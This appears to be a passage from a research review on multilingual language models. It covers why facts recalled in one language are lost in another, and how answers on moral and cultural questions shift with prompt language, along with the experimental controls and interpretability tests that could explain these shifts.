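The added difference was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions), although the estimates for some languages were very uncertain. It was small at the input and largest, on average, in the middle layers, where models share the most between languages. It was already present after 500 training steps.

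The effect is modest. Two English-only models disagreed by 2.26 or 3.20, depending on the length of training. Adding a second language increased the disagreement by a median of 0.16 to 0.53 across the four conditions, or roughly 7% to 17%. Ordinary physical words, such as names of body parts, moved at least as much as the main set of concepts, so the effect isn't specifically cultural.

Some of the effect might not be due to the second language. The bilingual model had trained for twice as long as the other model when both had seen the same amount of English, and had seen half as much English when both had trained for equally long. No comparison could equalise both, so it would help to know how far English concepts move when the extra text is a different kind of English rather than a second language. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only one model for each bilingual condition and did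 not test whether the differences affect what the models write.

The two August studies are compatible because word positions can match well overall and still differ slightly. In the example above, the quarter turn moves an English word at (1, 1) to (−1, 1). If its German translation is at (−1.2, 0.9), the two words are still easy to match, but their positions differ slightly on both axes. The test with capital cities only required the right answer to become more likely, which can happen despite a shift of this size, whereas *Double Trouble* measured the shifts themselves. The studies also cover different subjects. Paris is the capital of France in every language, but a wedding dress may have different associations in texts in different languages.

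The values expressed in a multilingual model's English answers could therefore reflect what it learned from other languages, even if its concepts are largely shared. *Double Trouble* tested English words in models with different training, so it concerns lasting effects on the parameters. Whether a prompt in the second language would shift the same model's state further is a separate question.

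## Why a model knows a fact in one language and misses it in another

The effect of prompt language on a model's answers is best measured for questions of fact, because they have a right answer. When a model judges a family dispute differently in English and Chinese, it is hard to call either judgment a mistake.

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada, and it answered "多伦多" (Toronto). But the logit lens showed the English word "Ottawa" in its intermediate layers, so the model seems to have retrieved the right answer but failed to output it in Chinese.

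### Measuring consistency

Cross-lingual consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in two languages. For facts, a common measure counts only right answers:

consistency = facts right in both languages / facts right in at least one

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in English, 50 in Chinese and 45 in both. It is right in at least one language on 80 + 50 − 45 = 85 questions, so its consistency is 45/85, or 0.53. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a directional version, the share of facts right in English that are also right in the other language, which here is 45/80, or 0.56. Giving the same wrong answer in both languages doesn't raise either score.

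Wang and colleagues built a test called KLAR, with 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They scored the whole answer because a wrong answer can begin with the same token as the right one. For instance, BLOOM placed Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica ("南极洲"), in South America ("南美洲"), and both Chinese names share a first token. Consistency across languages was lowest for those with non-Latin scripts, such as Arabic, Chinese and Korean.

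### A right answer lost near the end

To find where the errors arise, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how highly the right answer ranked at each layer of Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M, both in the prompt language and in English. In Llama 2, both versions rose sharply from about layer 12. After layer 28 (of 32), the English version fell back while the prompt-language version kept rising. In BLOOM, the same two changes came at layers 15 and 19.

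They also compared internal states across languages for three kinds of question pairs. In Llama 2, the states for questions about different relations, such as a capital and an official language, diverged at around layer 9. The states for questions about the capitals of two different countries diverged from layer 12, and those for translations of the same question diverged only at layer 28. The model seems to determine what kind of fact the question is about, then the answer, and then how to word it.

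To study the errors, the researchers chose facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. The right answer rose in the middle layers much as it did when the model answered correctly, and the wrong one overtook it only in the last layers. They conclude that the model fails when it converts the answer into the output language. However, the lens may show the error later than it occurs, as it did in the token-counting experiment in the first section.

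Their remedy replaces the last layers with a linear map, which they fitted for each language on questions that the model had answered correctly:

final state ≈ W · h + b

Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, a net reduction in errors of only about 15% in each model. If most errors arose in the last layers, we might expect a larger gain, although a linear map is a crude replacement and the models may not know some of the facts in any language.

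### Recall that never gets going

Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Paths Not Taken* that most errors begin before the step where the model converts an English answer into the target language. They tested Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in English and five other languages. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English answer ranked first in the logit lens at around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first.

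The two studies disagree less than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues counted only errors on facts the model knew in English, while Lu and colleagues counted all errors, which may include facts the model doesn't know in any language. But Lu and colleagues found signs that the prompt language itself hinders recall. When the model is asked in English about Thailand's main religion, for example, the word "religion" tends to appear at the prompt's last position before the answer appears there. They saw this step at layer 16 for 43% of English prompts and 33% of prompts in other languages.

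They then tried to repair each kind of failure with a steering vector, starting with conversion. Llama could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked only to translate, but it answered just 21.3% of the factual questions correctly. The researchers therefore steered it at layer 21 from its average state on factual questions towards its average state on translation requests. When the model had found the right English answer, steering raised the rate of correct conversion from 39.6% to 67.7%.

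The second vector, for recall, was the model's average state on prompts that included five solved examples. The researchers added it at layer 3. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 points on average, and by nearly 38 points in the weakest language. Each vector was the same for every language and every type of fact, so it can't have supplied the answers. The model must have had knowledge that it was failing to use. Putting five solved examples in the prompt worked better than adding the vectors. The study covers only one model.

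Recall may also fail because the model doesn't recognise what the question is about. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to translate the names in the KLAR facts. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the answer in either direction, it got the fact right in both languages less than 10% of the time. They then added the English name to the question, as in "フランス (France)" in a Japanese prompt. This raised accuracy from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mainly on English, and from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B. The models still had to answer in the prompt language, so the English name probably helped before the final conversion into that language.

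Large reasoning models have a similar problem with names. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026), five models answered questions about local facts, such as an English question about a Serbian monastery. Accuracy was 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the question used the same script as the fact's original language, after controlling for differences between models, the source of the questions and reading ability in the question's language. Sharing a language or language family made no significant difference once script was accounted for.

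The gap remains even though these models almost always reason in English. When Bandarkar and colleagues started the reasoning of three of the models with the key name in its original language, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions in a different script and 0.5 points on the rest. Unrecognised names therefore seem to explain only part of the gap.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) found gaps in more recent models too. It tested eight models on official statistics about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. On Nigerian statistics, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 scored 28% or 29% in English and 19% to 24% in Yorùbá. On British and American statistics, the eight models averaged about 50% in English and 27% in Yorùbá.

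To test whether the models knew the Nigerian facts but couldn't express them, the researchers let the models answer in English. This changed average accuracy by less than two points in each of four Nigerian languages, and the researchers conclude that the models don't know these facts. But this is a weak test, because most of the answers are figures, which need little translation. The researchers did not repeat it with facts about Britain and America, where the models knew far more in English and lost far more accuracy in Yorùbá. Since figures are easy to write, a loss that large suggests that the models often failed to understand the question or recall the answer.

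The type of failure may also depend on the script. Von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) report in *PolyFact* that OLMo 2 7B often gave the right answer in English when the question was in another Latin-script language. For questions in languages such as Chinese, it more often answered in the language of the question but got the fact wrong.

They tried to fix both problems by rewarding correct answers in the right language, with a bonus when the answers in all 12 languages were right. On KLAR, this raised OLMo's accuracy from 24.6% to 33.0% in seven languages used in training and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others. None of the four training methods they compared was best on every test.

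### Facts that stay in the language they came from

A model may also have learned a fact in a form that another language can't easily reach. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this by inventing facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They trained models from scratch on two languages, controlled how often each fact appeared in each, and fitted this equation:

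accuracy in A = constant + a · (exposures in A) + b · (exposures in B)

transfer score = 100 · b / a

The score shows how much a text about a fact in another language improves accuracy, as a percentage of the improvement from a text in the same language. For example, if each English text adds 0.1 points to accuracy in English and each Arabic text adds 0.001, the score is 1%. The measured score for English and Arabic was 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters and 5.9% in one with 7 billion, so what either model learned in one language helped it very little in the other.

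The researchers then replaced Arabic with a copy of English in which every token had a different number. The two languages had the same grammar and meanings, but transfer was still about zero, even in a model with 7 billion parameters. When the researchers forced matching tokens to share half of their embedding, the score rose to 82.7%. So separate vocabularies can be enough to stop a model from transferring facts between languages.

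Dufter and Schütze's tiny models did align English with a similar copy, but the experiment tested whether words and sentences matched, not whether facts transferred. Real languages also share some tokens, such as names and numbers, which may help commercial models. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found very limited transfer from English to Persian when every mention of the facts' subjects was removed from the Persian training text.

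Experiments that change a fact in a trained model show a similar pattern. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes using English to change Llama-3.1-8B's answers by altering the weights of a few MLPs. With one editing method, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German and 59% in Hindi.

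They also calculated how much of an English edit carries over to the same fact in another language. If the edit adds a change r when the question is in English, it adds α · r when the question is in the other language. α peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. The edits are therefore partly tied to one language, but the original facts may not be, because an editing method may change a different layer from the one where the model stores the fact.

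### Whether larger models share more

If models fail because they can't reach shared knowledge, larger models might be expected to do better by sharing more. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found something different in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to compare two versions of the answer options at each layer:

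log ratio = log (probability of options in the prompt language / probability of options in English)

The ratio is above zero when the model favours the prompt language. The smaller models favoured English in the middle layers, but Gemma 2 27B favoured the prompt language from layer 22 onwards. Its internal states for different languages also overlapped less than those of the 9-billion-parameter model.

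Models tended to be less accurate and less consistent in languages with a higher ratio. In Qwen, the correlation between this ratio and consistency on a reading test weakened from −0.4 in the smallest model to zero in the largest. On a commonsense test it stayed at about −0.9, though that test covered only ten languages. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models can process each language more separately without doing worse because they can store and retrieve more information in each.

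They also tested cause and effect by steering the models towards English. In Gemma 2 2B, this made answers more accurate and more consistent with the English ones, while steering away from English reduced both accuracy and consistency. Larger models gained less, and Qwen 2.5 32B sometimes became more consistent but less accurate. None of the three tests measures recall alone, and the reading test includes the passage that contains the answer.

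Other evidence suggests that larger models share more across languages. Anthropic found more overlap between languages in the larger of two Claude models, and *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) found that larger Gemma models represent Serbian more similarly in its Latin and Cyrillic scripts. But *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found that the circuits for different languages became more alike with size only in some model families, while in others the similarity levelled off or changed little.

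These findings can both be true because a larger model may have more shared content and more information about the prompt language. In the two-number example, suppose the French prompt about opposites produces (2, −0.2) in a small model and (4, 0.2) in a larger one. The first number, which stands for size, has doubled, but the top word in the logit lens has changed from "big" to "grand". The larger model therefore shares more by one measure even though it has moved towards French by the other.

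Consistency scores don't settle the question either. They rise with size in the study by Liu and colleagues, but so does accuracy, and a model that is right more often will be right in both languages more often. If accuracy is a in each language and the right answers are otherwise unrelated, the expected consistency is a / (2 − a):

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
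| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

Consistency rose by 0.27 between the smallest and largest models, but the consistency expected from accuracy alone rose by 0.23. Higher accuracy could therefore explain most of the improvement.

Larger models do better on more direct tests of knowledge transfer between languages, though *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) reports that the gains shrink as models grow. In Gaber and colleagues' English–Arabic test, the larger model scored higher, but still only 5.9%.

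### Questions without an answer key

The work on facts shows that the prompt language can change an answer's content well before the model puts it into words. Lu and colleagues recovered many right answers by changing the model's internal state at layer 3. The same could happen with a moral judgement, so if a model gives different verdicts in two languages, the difference may arise before the final layers.

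It is harder to tell whether a model has lost an answer when the question calls for a judgement. We can call "Toronto" an error only because we know that Canada's capital is Ottawa. Llama 2 also switched answers between layers on the question about the Japanese school year, but the later answer was right. If a model's middle layers favoured "guilty" and its Chinese reply was "not guilty", we couldn't tell from the logit lens whether the model had lost its original judgement or corrected an English default.

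Most of the remedies have the same limitation. Von Rad and colleagues' reward works only for questions with a right answer, and they warn that their training could also make biased associations more consistent across languages. Steering a model towards English might make its opinions agree across languages, but Lim and colleagues caution that English-centred methods could reinforce cultural biases outside reasoning tasks.

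Facts with several valid answers are a closer comparison to values. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) measured how much the mix of answers differed between languages when four models were asked the same questions repeatedly in six languages. On this measure, where zero means no difference, the average was 0.13 for capitals, 0.40 for a person's city of origin and 0.41 for occupations. A person can have more than one occupation, so different answers in two languages may both be true.

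Manev then asked Gemma 3 12B questions in English but told it to take the perspective of someone from a German-, Spanish- or Bulgarian-speaking background. In most comparisons, its answers moved towards those it gave when asked in that language. Manev concludes that the inconsistency arises at least partly from which answer the model selects, since it could already give the other answers in English. If opinions work the same way, a model may be able to give either verdict in both languages, with the prompt language making one more likely.

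## How answers about values change with the prompt language, and what could cause it

A model's answers to questions about values often change with the prompt language, but they don't reliably move closer to the views of people who speak that language. The same change of language can move two models' answers in opposite directions. Some differences disappear when researchers reword the questions, so a change in the answers isn't always a change in the model's judgement.

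### Moral dilemmas in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated questions from English test sets and a Chinese one into the other languages. They also used UniMoral, a test set that needs no translation because speakers of each language supplied both the scenarios and the judgements.

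In one English question, someone has stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model had to decide whether this was a reasonable explanation. In English, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, it said yes. In Arabic, it said no, reasoning that the trainer could no longer train effectively. The Russian answer also treated the break as a possible sign of an inefficient trainer, but still accepted the explanation. In Hindi, the model gave no verdict that the researchers' software could read.

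Farid and colleagues scored the models by their agreement with the majority of human judges, using a version of the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1. On UniMoral, the average score was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If Hindi prompts made models adopt Hindi speakers' morals, the models should have agreed with Hindi-speaking judges about as often as they agreed with English-speaking judges when prompted in English. Chinese prompts also had no advantage on the Chinese test set, where Russian prompts scored highest, at 0.51, and English prompts scored slightly higher than Chinese ones.

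The average Hindi score is about as low as we would expect from models that ignored the questions, so it is poor evidence that the models have different moral values in Hindi. If half of the right answers are A and half are B, a model that always answers A has an F1 score of 0.67 for A and 0 for B, which averages to 0.33. The scenarios also differ between languages, so some sets may be harder than others.

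The researchers then had one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, explain its verdicts, and used another model to label the ethical theories in the explanations. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for well-being, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where duty-based ethics came first. Farid and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is more alike across languages than their verdicts are. However, part of the similarity may come from the prompts, some of which named a theory. One told the model, in Hindi, that it was an expert in utilitarian ethics.

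### The user's language and the user's country

A prompt in Hindi suggests that the user is probably Indian. To separate the effect of the language from that of the country, Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. Some prompts were in English and some in the main language of the user's country, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The cleanest measure of the language effect keeps the stated country the same:

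language effect = score in the local language with the country stated − score in English with the country stated

In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice became slightly more collectivist (an effect of −0.144), while Gemini 2.5 Flash's became slightly more individualist (+0.139). The effect for GPT-5.4 was +0.094, which was not statistically significant.

The effects have opposite signs in different models, which makes two explanations less likely: that the formal style of some languages makes all advice sound more collectivist, and that the rating models are biased against those languages. In either case, we would expect all three models to move in the same direction. But the effects are small. With three comparisons, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Claude's p-value is about at that threshold, and Gemini's, at 0.034, is above it.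 There were also only ten dilemmas, the translations came from Google Translate, and the two rating models agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575.

Stating the country often made more difference. These are average scores across the three models:

| Prompt | India (Hindi) | China (Chinese) | Mexico (Spanish) | Germany (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country | 3.15 | 3.95 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
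| Local language, country stated | 2.93 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 4.15 |
| English, country stated | 3.05 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 4.40 |

In Spanish, adding "I am from Mexico" lowered the score by 0.53. Once the prompt named the country, changing the language made almost no difference. In Hindi, the score was already low without a stated country, perhaps because Hindi strongly suggests that the user is from India, whereas Spanish is spoken in many countries. Chinese doesn't fit this explanation, because it also suggests mainly one country, but its scores followed the same pattern as Spanish. The ratings in the first row are also less certain, because the rating models received the user's country even when the prompt didn't mention it.

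Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, separated language and country in a survey of cultural attitudes. They gave it to six models in English and Chinese, with no stated country or with an instruction to reflect the United States or China. The survey, which the psychologist Geert Hofstede developed, yields six scores, including one for individualism. The researchers measured how far a model was from a country's published results:

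distance = sum of |model's score − country's score| over the six dimensions

Summed over all six models, the distance to China was 1,350 in English and 1,145 in Chinese. Adding an instruction to reflect China lowered it to 948 in English and 1,059 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 were closer to the United States than to China under every condition, although a Chinese company developed them. Asking the questions in Chinese was enough to bring GPT-4.1, an American model, close to China.

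Luther and Brown changed questions about "you" into questions about "the average person" to make sure the models would answer. Their results may therefore show which people a model describes when asked about an average person, and that isn't the same as what it would recommend when giving advice.

The prompt language can affect answers more than a stated nationality does. Helwe et al. (2025) gave 15 models a political questionnaire in 33 languages, as Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) describe in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The models' positions spread about two and a half times as widely across languages as across the nationalities they were told to assume. The study used machine-translated questions, so the translations may account for some of the spread across languages.

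### Patterns that cultural psychology would predict

If a language activated a whole cultural outlook, it should have consistent effects across different kinds of task. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight tasks on which East Asian and American people tend to differ. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, and also tested an image generator from each company. Each system did each task 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

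One task is to choose the two words that go together best from a group such as "seagull", "sky" and "dog". Americans more often pair the two animals, while East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies. The average score for pairing by relationship was almost the same in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04) because the two models changed in opposite directions. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the reverse of the human pattern. The published averages imply that GPT-4o scored about 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English, which follows the human pattern.

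Results on the other tasks were mixed. When judging why a colleague was always late, the models gave slightly more weight to collective causes in Chinese, as expected. When describing pictures, they mentioned more objects in English, although studies of people would predict more background detail in Chinese. ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs when asked in English how often it would ideally like to have calm, pleasant feelings, so these ratings can't show any finer preference. Hu and colleagues attribute them to its training as a cheerful assistant, but didn't test that explanation.

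Hu and colleagues conclude that language does not switch these models between stable cultural outlooks. Their results support this, but also show that language can have a large effect on an individual model. The 100 runs rule out much of the random variation, but each run repeated the same wording, so they compare particular prompts as much as languages.

Answers can also differ culturally between languages when the question doesn't mention culture. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, based on real chatbot conversations. They gave them to five models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Then they translated all the answers into English and asked another model which culture each one reflected. It assigned most answers to a culture associated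 with the original language, so the language had affected the content of the answers as well as their wording.

Jain and Chopra tested for cultural context and the quality of the advice, not for what the models considered right or wrong, so their results don't establish that the models held different values. An adviser who recommends a local bank to one client and a foreign bank to another may have the same priorities in both cases.

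### Rival explanations and their controls

A translated question may not mean quite the same thing as the original. Researchers can check for this by using several independent translations. Levy Yeyati and colleagues did so with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that yields an economic score (higher is further right) and a social score (higher is more authoritarian). They tested five models in English, Spanish and French with the official versions, and again with new machine translations of the English text. They also reworded the questionnaire in all three languages by translating it into German and back.

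The table gives a few of the changes in score from English to the other language:

| Model | Language and score | Official version | New translation | Reworded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | French, economic | +4.78 | +5.63 | +2.59 |
| GPT-3.5 | Spanish, economic | +2.13 | +2.66 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | French, economic | −1.72 | −1.63 | −3.06 |
| Mistral Large | French, social | −2.04 | −2.27 | −1.67 |
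| Qwen-2.5 | Spanish, economic | 0.00 | +0.59 | −1.47 |

With the official versions, 13 differences between languages did not depend on just a few of the statements. Twelve of them remained with the new translations, so bad official translations can't explain the overall pattern. Rewording the statements mattered more, removing GPT-3.5's shift to the right in Spanish and producing a shift to the left in Qwen-2.5. Rewording the English questionnaire alone was associated with a change of 0.9 to 2.5 points in the economic score of four models, as large as many of the differences between languages.

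Farid and colleagues used a weaker check on their translations. They turned scenarios into vectors with a separate language model and found that translations of the same scenario lay close together. This would detect a translation about the wrong subject, but it may miss a small error that reverses a moral judgement, such as a missing "not". It also helps to vary the language a test starts in, which is usually English. The C-Voices dilemmas in *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026), for example, began in Chinese.

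Another possible cause is that the model understands some languages less well. If it misreads a dilemma in Swahili, it may give a different verdict because it is judging a different situation. In the tests by Farid and colleagues, the larger Qwen3.5 models improved most in weaker languages such as Arabic and Hindi, which suggests that lack of ability caused some of the gap. But the largest Gemma 4 model did worse in those two languages than some smaller ones. A good control would be to ask the model factual questions about the same story in the same language, such as who demanded the paternity test. If it can't answer them, its verdict is weak evidence about its values.

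When another model grades the answers, its ability in each language also affects the scores. Jain and Chopra tested this by translating some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even though the grader now read them in Hindi. So the original Hindi answers probably were worse.

The format of the answer can create false differences as well. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas in Korean, each with options labelled A and B. They asked each question 40 times and swapped the two options in half of the runs. This is a standard way to cancel out a preference for one letter. They then measured how firmly a model favoured one side:

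commitment = average over all dilemmas of 2 · |P − 0.5|

P is the share of runs in which the model chose a particular side. On one dilemma, Claude Fable 5 chose the same side in 93% of runs, which gives a commitment of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 runs, whichever side had that label. Its P was therefore 0.5 and its commitment was 0, the same as for a model that weighed both sides and found them equal.

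Opus gave mostly the same letter in both option orders on 61% of the dilemmas when the researchers used it through a command-line program, but on 22% when they let it reason first. A model that ignored the options in this way in Hindi but read them in English would seem neutral in Hindi and opinionated in English. To rule this out, researchers can report, for each language, how often the answer letter stays the same after the options are swapped. Software such as *QSTN* (2025) can automatically reverse the options and change their labels.

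Finally, most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so even the same prompt can produce different answers. To control for this, researchers can run each prompt several times in each language and compare the variation within a language with the difference between languages. In the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, 12 of the 13 differences that held up across the statements were more than twice as large as their standard deviation over four runs. As another control, Jain and Chopra added random strings of characters to questions of cultural knowledge. This lowered accuracy, but accuracy didn't differ significantly from one string to another, while it did differ significantly between languages.

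Questionnaires seem especially sensitive to small changes in how the instructions are worded. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five wordings of the instructions for several tasks. The standard deviation across wordings was 9.3% of the average for a questionnaire about personal values, but 2.5% for decisions in realistic scenarios. A difference between languages is therefore more convincing if it appears in scenarios too.

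Models that pass strict screening for robustness can give similar answers across languages. Weeber et al. (2026), as summarised by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, started with 15 models and kept the six that met the study's robustness standards. On 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, the overall differences between languages were negligible. Clear differences appeared on only a few issues, such as environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. These languages are closely related and come from one region, so the result may not hold for Hindi or Chinese.

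### Three accounts of a real difference

A difference that survives all these controls could arise at several points inside the model. On the late-output account, the model's value state is the same in every language, and differences arise only when the model words its answer. In the paternity-test story from the start of this subject, the middle layers would produce the same judgement of the parents in English and Chinese. The later layers would turn it into different verdicts, perhaps because a phrase that assigns blame is less common in Chinese text.

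The language-as-cue account holds that the same internal processes handle values across languages, but that the prompt language shifts their state before the model words its answer. A Chinese prompt might lead the model to treat the family in question as Chinese, and so to give more weight to the parents' wishes. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) suggests a similar mechanism, in which the prompt language activates country-specific representations. When models imitated survey respondents from 27 countries, prompts in the local language generally made the imitations more accurate, though not for every model or population. The mechanism remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes from the models' answers, not their internals.

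The separate-values account holds that the model represents values differently in different languages. It might have learned one idea of parental authority from English texts and another from Chinese texts, just as models in earlier experiments learned invented facts in one language and couldn't use them in another. Farid and colleagues searched for phrases in OLMo 2 32B's moral reasoning that were identical to phrases in its training text. Among matching documents with a known web address, about 97% were in English for English answers and 89% were in Chinese for Chinese answers. Because a Chinese answer can share very few identical phrases with an English document, these figures are weaker evidence of separate sources for each language than they seem. Farid and colleagues also note that a match doesn't show that a document caused a judgement.

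These accounts predict different results from activation patching. Say that a model condemns the parents' ultimatum in English and accepts it in Chinese. Researchers could record the part of the middle-layer state that carries the judgement in the English run and write it over the corresponding part in the Chinese run, while making sure that the reply is still in Chinese. They could also try two related interventions:

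| Intervention in the Chinese run | Late-output account | Language-as-cue account | Separate-values account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the judgement from the English run | The verdict still accepts the ultimatum | The verdict condemns it, in Chinese | No reliable effect, because Chinese uses a different representation |
| Replace only the information that the prompt is in Chinese | No change, if the reply stays in Chinese | The verdict moves towards the English one | The verdict may change, if this switches the model to its English values |
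| Add a steering vector for condemnation, made from English prompts | The verdict moves towards condemnation | The verdict moves towards condemnation | Little effect, although a vector made from Chinese prompts works |

The first intervention isn't enough on its own, because two of the accounts predict that the verdict won't change. In the late-output account, this is because the inserted judgement is the same as the one it replaces, while in the separate-values account the judgement is different but the Chinese run can't use it. The third intervention helps to distinguish these two accounts. Patching a judgement from one Chinese story into another is a useful check, since a method that fails even within Chinese can't be used to study the difference between languages.

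Copying the whole state would be simpler, but the results could be misleading. In the word-translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues, the state at the last position also encoded the output language. Copying an English state might therefore make the model reply in English and give its usual English verdict, a result consistent with all three accounts. Patching a single position may also have too little effect, because later layers can still use the Chinese story at the other positions to form the judgement again. And if the verdict is a letter, the patch may transfer only the letter. Reversing the options in one of the two prompts would reveal this, because transferring the letter would then produce a different answer from transferring the judgement.

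Several explanations may be true at once. For instance, a model might treat Hindi as a cue about the user and also have trouble expressing a careful judgement in Hindi. How much each cause contributes could differ between languages, models and moral questions.

### Similar states with opposite verdicts

Earlier experiments found that models share many concepts across languages and often have similar internal states for translations of the same text. These findings don't establish that a model's values are also shared, as a small invented example shows.

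Let the first number of a state stand for the content of the paternity-test story and the second for the model's leaning, with positive numbers against the parents and negative numbers in their favour. Suppose the English story produces the state (10, 0.5) and its Chinese translation produces (10, −0.5). Their cosine similarity is:

(10 · 10 − 0.5 · 0.5) / (√100.25 · √100.25) = 99.75 / 100.25 ≈ 0.995

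By this measure the two states are almost identical, which is reasonable, since they represent the same people and events. But suppose a later layer multiplies the second number by 8 to get a score s, and the model condemns the parents with this probability:

P(condemn) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The score is 4 in English and −4 in Chinese, so the probability drops from about 98% to about 2% and the verdict flips. The difference along the second axis is small compared with the part of the state that represents the story's content, but the decision depends only on that axis.

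Two states can also have a low similarity and still lead to the same verdict. For example, (10, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) do so with a similarity of only 0.05. Similarity scores also depend on what researchers subtract first. Subtracting the average of the English and Chinese states, (10, 0), from both leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), which have a similarity of −1.

Averaging states across languages, as Dumas and colleagues did, would remove the difference, because the model is undecided at the average, (10, 0). Their result therefore does not show whether the original states contained different judgements.

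This example follows the language-as-cue account, because both languages use the same axis but have different positions on it. Inserting the English 0.5 into the Chinese state would flip the Chinese verdict. Under the late-output account, both states would be (10, 0.5), and the later layers would process them differently. Under the separate-values account, the Chinese verdict might depend on a third number that has no effect in English. A high similarity score is compatible with all three accounts.

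Real models may not work this way, but the example shows that researchers who want to know whether values are shared have to find the part of the internal state that a judgement uses and test what happens when they change it. A difference in the internal state alone also doesn't show that a model will behave differently. Mukherjee and colleagues found small shifts in English concepts after bilingual training, and they advise developers to check whether such shifts affect generated text before drawing conclusions about a model's behaviour.

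### Whether a stable difference is a disposition

People often speak of a model's disposition, meaning a lasting tendency that explains its answers. If a model reliably answers the same question differently in English and Chinese, it isn't obvious what its disposition is.

One reading is that the model has a single disposition and that the prompt language interferes with it. Researchers would then try to find that disposition, for instance by averaging over many prompts or by reading the model's state before the language affects it. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt of this kind by Mazeika et al., who asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted a scale of preferences to each model, and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation. The preferences were still coherent after translation into seven languages. However,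 a model could have coherent preferences in both Chinese and English and still rank the outcomes differently in each.

Another reading is that the model's disposition itself depends on the language. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, so we describe its solubility relative to a particular liquid. In the same way, a model might be disposed to condemn the parents when it reads in English and to support them when it reads in Chinese. Trhlik and colleagues defend a similar view of context, describing a model's preferences as a "context-indexed family of stances". They had five models make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of the models' preferences stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

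They also found that the version with no task had leanings of its own, rather than an average of the others'. They varied the task, not the language, but the same may be true of English, which researchers often use as the neutral baseline. A model's English answer may be no closer to its "real" view than its Chinese answer.

How to interpret the difference depends partly on where it arises. If the late-output account is correct, the model makes a single judgement, and it makes sense to say that the Chinese wording distorts it. If the separate-values account is correct, there may be no common judgement. The language-as-cue account fits either description, because the model has one way of judging cases but uses the language as information about the case. Similarly, a person who gives different advice to a Chinese and an American family may be applying one set of values to different circumstances.

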